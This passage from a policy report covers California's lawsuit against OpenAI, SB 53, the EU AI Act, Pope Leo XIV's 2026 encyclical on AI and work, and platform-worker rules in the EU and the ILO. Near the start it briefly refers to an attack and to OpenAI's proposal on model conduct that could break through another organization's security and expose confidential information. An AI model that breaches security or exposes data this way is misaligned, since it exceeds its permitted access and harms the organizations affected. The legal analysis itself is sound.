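Californians have used the same law against statements about labor. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike, claiming it had lied about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech, which is punishable if misleading. Nike settled the next year, before any court had decided whether it lied, and paid $1.5 million to a labor monitoring group. Companies could avoid this kind of liability by telling the truth or saying less.

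SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state most likely built its case on other law because the attack fits the act poorly. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or a catastrophe, and a stolen dataset is none of these. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules. In August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposal covered conduct that could break through another organization's security and expose confidential information, which closely describes the July attack.

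The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. It wants the court to order them to end the practices and give up the profits from them, and to charge each defendant $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalty would total $400,000. It could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements or the people who relied on them. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than the penalty.

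OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. These points may affect what a judge orders, but other labs' failures would not make OpenAI's statements true. The case is less than three weeks old, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

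Four nonprofits have taken a related approach in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings as evidence that they know their products are dangerous. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly," and a stock market filing in which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the state because, since 2004, they have had to show they lost money or property. If the nonprofits' argument succeeds, companies may become less willing to publish such warnings.

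### Would the laws have come without the principles?

The tests used on the Harvester judgment (dates, wording, testimony and comparison) lead to different conclusions for Europe and California. In Europe, the wording and the Commission's testimony show that much of the Act's content came from the experts, but not that the EU would have left AI alone without them. The EU had regulated dangerous products for decades through safety checks and technical standards, and the Act uses the same methods. Medical device makers, for example, already had to manage risks and keep records. The experts probably made the most difference to the rules on human oversight and bias, which older product law had mostly ignored.

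The chapter on general-purpose models draws even less on the 2019 guidelines. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. Governments and the Parliament developed it during the negotiations, and it became one of the most disputed parts of the Act after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An event put the subject on the agenda, as thalidomide did for drug testing, although the release of a popular product is very different from a medical disaster.

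A government that wants to control AI evidently doesn't need an ethics document to persuade it. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and public generative AI services in 2023, before the EU had finished its AI Act, and control of information was a major reason. China is only a rough comparison, because in 2019 it joined the other G20 governments in endorsing AI principles based on the OECD's.

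The case for influence is stronger in California, because SB 53 enforces companies' own frameworks. Legislators already wanted a law, as SB 1047 shows, but the frameworks made possible a version that the governor would sign. SB 53 is stronger than no law but weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and companies could point to their frameworks as a reason not to go further. Congress had similarly adopted the text of Sullivan's code without the penalties.

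The rules now in force are mostly the ones closest to what leading developers had already agreed to do, while the high-risk duties have been delayed and Colorado's duty of care has been dropped. Earlier voluntary practice may not explain this difference, because the frontier rules affect only a few very rich companies, whereas the high-risk rules would reach thousands of ordinary businesses, many of which had never signed any principles and had good reason to ask for more time.

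## The 2026 papal encyclical and rules for AI at work

The safety frameworks that California and New York wrote into law deal with catastrophes and have little to do with ordinary jobs. Pope Leo XIV discusses jobs at length in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that he signed on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. He wants people to be able to challenge hiring decisions that algorithms influence, and he wants employers that adopt AI to protect jobs and retrain workers. European law already covered much of the first demand, but it covers very little of the second, which would cost employers far more.

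### What Leo XIV asks for

Leo XIV thinks people need work to develop and take part in society, as well as to earn money. He accepts financial help for the poor in emergencies but not as the only response to poverty, so a country that automated most jobs and paid everyone an income would still worry him. He welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks, but writes that higher profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs." Because he specifies "systematically," a company still seems free to automate a single warehouse.

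He makes his most practical demands in paragraphs 156 and 164. The first is that every introduction of AI come with "verifiable measures" to protect workers' employment, retraining and participation. The second is that when algorithms influence hiring, lending or access to services, their decisions be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight." The table gives rough ratings of how precise each demand is.

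| Demand | Paragraph | Precision | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules on AI and work, including international ones | 155 | Low | What the rules should contain |
| Protection of jobs, retraining and participation whenever a company introduces AI | 156 | Low to moderate | How many jobs, for how long, and who verifies |
| Training open to everyone, without individuals bearing the whole cost | 156 | Low | How employers and the state share the cost |
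| Quality and dignity of work as a measure of a company's success | 156 | Low | How to measure either |
| Hiring decisions that people can understand and contest, with oversight | 164 | Moderate | Who oversees, and what a successful challenge leads to |
| Checks on worker protection and forced labor in technology supply chains | 179 | Moderate | Which companies, and what penalty |

A legislature could turn paragraph 164 into a procedure fairly easily, by requiring a written reason, an appeal and a regulator. Paragraph 156 is harder to turn into law. If a bank with 1,000 call-center workers installs a chatbot, it could guarantee all their jobs for five years, or it could offer everyone a two-week course and then dismiss 800 of them. An auditor could verify either measure. Leo XIV evidently wants something closer to the first, but a court would need a rule that distinguishes the two.

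In *Dignity of Work*, a labor lawyer's commentary on the encyclical, Bell explains that the encyclical's purpose is to identify principles, not to propose detailed legal rules. That is a fair defense, and Catholic writers defended Leo XIII in much the same way, but it means that others have to supply the details.

In paragraph 155 of the 2026 encyclical, Leo XIV writes that the unions, associations, cooperatives and welfare organizations that grew out of the tradition of *Rerum Novarum* "contributed decisively to improving labor legislation." He credits these organizations rather than the letter itself, which fits the German record of Christian unions and the Centre Party well. "Decisively" is too strong for Australia, where labor legislation came mostly from tariff politics and a secular labor movement.

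He adds that these instruments are "no longer sufficient by themselves" and asks political leaders, unions, businesses and scientists to develop new protections together. He also wants unions to represent people in new types of employment. These people include the workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies, many of them young women on very low pay. He demands supply chain checks to help them, and the EU's due diligence directive could eventually require some of these checks, even though it has been cut back.

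### Automated decisions about applicants and employees

Most large firms already use software to help manage people. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's labor law blog, cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. Ninety percent of the American managers, and 79 percent on average in the European countries, worked at firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool. These tools include simple scheduling and time-tracking software, so the figures don't show how many firms use algorithms to hire or fire people. Nearly two-thirds of the managers using such tools had at least one concern about whether they could trust them.

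Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company may use such decisions if it needs them for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand a human review and contest the result. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. All three tests in paragraph 164 were therefore partly law in Europe eight years before the encyclical.

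The GDPR defines an automated decision as one based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a loophole. If software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter rejects the bottom 350 with one click, the employer can argue that a person made the decision. Courts have narrowed this loophole. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in several Uber dismissals was little more than symbolic. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. Still, an applicant who never learns how the employer used the ranking will struggle to show that the employer relied on it heavily. Leo XIV's test is broader because it applies whenever algorithms "influence" the choice.

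The EU's AI Act comes closer to his wording. It classifies AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on the system's output. According to Wolters Kluwer, however, the Act doesn't give every worker the full sequence of explanation, challenge and review. Because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, Article 86 probably won't help an applicant before December 2027. A ban on AI that infers employees' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

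Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, and it took effect that October. It requires AI at work to be safe, reliable and transparent and to respect human dignity, and employers must tell workers when they use it. It also set up an observatory at the labor ministry to study AI's effects on employment. A worker would find it hard to win a case on the dignity clause alone. The law is seven months older than the encyclical, so the encyclical can't be the source of that clause. The clause resembles Catholic teaching, but human dignity is also the subject of the first article of the EU's charter of rights.

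American rules vary by state and city. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, and an Illinois law in force since January 2026 makes employers disclose their use of AI in hiring and bars discriminatory uses. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and paragraph 164 would go further than that bill.

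### Platform workers in the EU

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use algorithms to assign jobs, set pay and remove workers. Most platforms treat these people as self-employed, so they usually have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a survey of about 1,000 French delivery workers. Once they had paid their own costs, these workers made under €4 an hour, while the minimum wage was roughly three times as high.

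The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to deal with both problems. If a platform controls how people work, the law presumes they are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how their automated systems judge performance and consult workers' representatives before changing them. They may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

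That last rule matters because algorithms make mistakes that affect people's livelihoods. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that in the organization's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had cut off their account at least once. The companies later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. Workers who answer such a survey may have had worse experiences than average, but even a much lower error rate would justify a human check.

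EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) adds that unions expect some governments to use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

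A worker normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, so a courier in Milan can now use the new rules, while one in Berlin still depends on older German law. The EU can fine governments that are late in adopting a directive, but the money doesn't go to the people who lacked protection. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers.

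A further problem in Germany is that food delivery platforms often hire couriers through subcontractors. A presumption that couriers are employees helps less if the employer is a small firm that may disappear. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has urged the government to present a bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support that idea in *Employees without Employers*.

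In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands had not yet implemented the directive, so the regulators must have used an older law, most likely the GDPR.

### The ILO convention of June 2026

The International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193, its first on platform work, on June 12, 2026. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention covers platform workers, including people who label data online, whether or not they are employees.

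The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to make platforms tell workers how automated systems affect them. A worker can ask for a written explanation of a decision that seriously harms their access to work. If the platform withholds pay or closes an account, the worker can ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement." The EU directive is stricter because it requires a person to make the original decision to suspend or dismiss a worker.

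Bot Populi, a site that covers technology and development, criticizes the convention for not requiring platforms to disclose what their algorithms are designed to achieve or which categories of data they use. A courier could learn that an algorithm had lowered her rating but not that it had counted her sick days. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, acknowledges significant compromises but describes the text as a foundation for national laws and lawsuits.

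Pay is one of the convention's weakest points. Platform workers who count as employees must receive at least the minimum wage, if there is one. Governments need only "give consideration" to similar protection for the self-employed. Like the ILO's 1998 declaration, the convention doesn't require a living wage, even for employees.

Convention 193 comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so June 2027 is the earliest possible date. In the meantime, Wolters Kluwer suggests using it as a benchmark for ordinary workplaces too, because a worker needs an explanation when software has power over her livelihood, whether it belongs to a delivery app or a warehouse. But the article concedes that workplaces differ. A warehouse worker with a union may already have a grievance procedure, in which case copying every platform rule would add little.

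| Rule | What it offers workers or applicants | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (2016) | Human review of serious decisions that a computer makes alone, with exceptions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act (2024) | Notice and an explanation when employers use high-risk AI | Ban on emotion recognition in force; high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive (2024) | A presumption of employment, and human decisions on dismissal | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |
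| Italy's AI law (2025) | Notice of AI at work, and general duties of transparency and respect for dignity | In force since October 2025 |
| ILO Convention 193 (June 2026) | Explanation and review of serious automated decisions by platforms | Not in force before June 2027 |

The encyclical can't have caused any of the first four, because they are older. The convention came four weeks after Leo XIV signed the encyclical, but the ILO had put the subject on its agenda in 2023 and held a first round of negotiations in 2025. Catholic delegates cited the encyclical in the final days. The International Catholic Migration Commission reports that its president did so in a statement to the conference on June 9, two days before the committee approved the text (ICMC, 2026). These appeals could have encouraged a few delegates, but the vote was so lopsided that they can't have changed the result.

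### Job protection and retraining

None of the rules in the table requires an employer to keep or retrain anyone when it introduces AI. Some older laws do part of this. A 1998 EU directive, for example, requires an employer to consult workers' representatives about avoiding mass layoffs and helping workers retrain, but only once it is already considering such layoffs. Leo XIV, by contrast, writes that "it is not enough to react only when jobs disappear."

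Germany's Works Constitution Act of 1972 is a closer match. If a company with more than 20 employees plans fundamentally new working methods that could seriously harm its staff, it must negotiate with the works council. The council can force the company to accept a social plan, which typically provides severance pay and sometimes retraining, but can't force it to keep the jobs. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers to disclose in mass layoff notices whether automation was a reason. The disclosures provide useful data but don't protect workers.

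Unions have won some of this by contract. The 2023 agreements between Las Vegas casinos and the union for hotel and restaurant workers include severance pay of $2,000 for each year worked if new technology eliminates someone's job. Such contracts are precise and enforceable, and unions didn't need an encyclical to negotiate them, but they cover only workplaces with a union strong enough to win them.

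Employers have a serious objection to making paragraph 156 a general law. A bank that must protect 1,000 call-center jobs will compete with a new firm that never had a call center, so the rule could penalize companies for having employed people. It could also discourage hiring, since every new employee would make later automation more expensive. A supporter could answer that without such a rule, the workers bear the whole cost of a change that benefits everyone else. A levy on all firms to pay for retraining would meet much of the objection, and it would fit Leo XIV's wish that the cost of adapting not fall "solely on individuals." But he also asks that jobs be saved, which the levy would not do.

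### Who has taken up the encyclical

In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), delivered to the International Catholic Legislators Network on August 21, Leo XIV asked legislators directly for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight of AI. He mentioned workers only briefly, in a warning against subordinating their dignity to "the optimization of systems." He did not repeat the demands on job protection or hiring, and his most specific request was for policies to strengthen marriage and families. The network's members come from many countries, so they can't vote together on a bill as the Centre Party's deputies could.

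In September, Leo XIV called for negotiation and shared responsibility to protect the dignity of work (Canales, 2026, *León XIV reclama una responsabilidad compartida para que el progreso no deje*). On October 30, he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known and that institutions, especially international ones, now have to put them into practice, Catholic World News reported. His point is sensible, and it also applies to his own encyclical, which creates no institution to check the "verifiable measures."

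Unions have been the most enthusiastic about the encyclical. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told O'Connell (2026), in *AFL-CIO president*, that it "could have been a document written by the trade union movement." Her praise suggests unions will use the text. It also means they already wanted most of what is in it. If they win a law on AI and jobs, the pope's contribution will be as hard to separate from theirs as it was in the 1930s.

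In Italy, labor lawyers, unionists, employers and economists debated the encyclical in a law journal, *LavoroDirittiEuropa*. Famiglia Cristiana's *Leone XIV e l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that they treated the text as an appeal to govern AI, not to oppose it. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley have also endorsed it (McLellan, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, 2026). Endorsements take little effort, so a bill or union contract that adopted one of the encyclical's demands would be much better evidence of influence, especially if the demand had no earlier source.

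### Whether it will shape law

Hengesbaugh argues in *How Pope Leo's encyclical letter could influence emerging global AI regulation* that the encyclical may reinforce existing calls for privacy and labor protections, transparency, and international cooperation. He advises companies on data law at Baker McKenzie, so he has no obvious reason to want stricter rules. His claim is modest and plausible, since a legislator who already favors a right to human review can now cite a respected authority in support.

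In *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, Kochan cites a more ambitious precedent, calling *Rerum Novarum* the moral foundation for progressive labor legislation, including the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. But that act also needed strong unions and large Democratic majorities, and the new encyclical would probably need similar support to have the same influence as *Rerum Novarum*.

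The case against the encyclical leading to new law is that it is more precise where law already exists. Leo XIV is fairly precise about automated hiring, where European governments legislated first, but vague about protecting jobs, where no general law exists and the cost is high. Governments have also postponed the AI Act's rules on hiring, and most of them missed the platform deadline even though they were legally bound to meet it. The encyclical binds no government, so it is unlikely to move them faster than the threat of a fine does.

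The 23 EU countries that missed the deadline still have to pass their laws, however, so Catholic legislators and unions have a chance to influence them. The directive already settles the main rights of platform workers, but it sets only a minimum. A government could extend the human review of dismissals to warehouses and offices, or require companies to employ couriers directly, as the Bundesrat suggested. Legislators could quote paragraph 164 in support of such rules. The encyclical would be less help in drafting a rule on how many jobs an employer has to keep.
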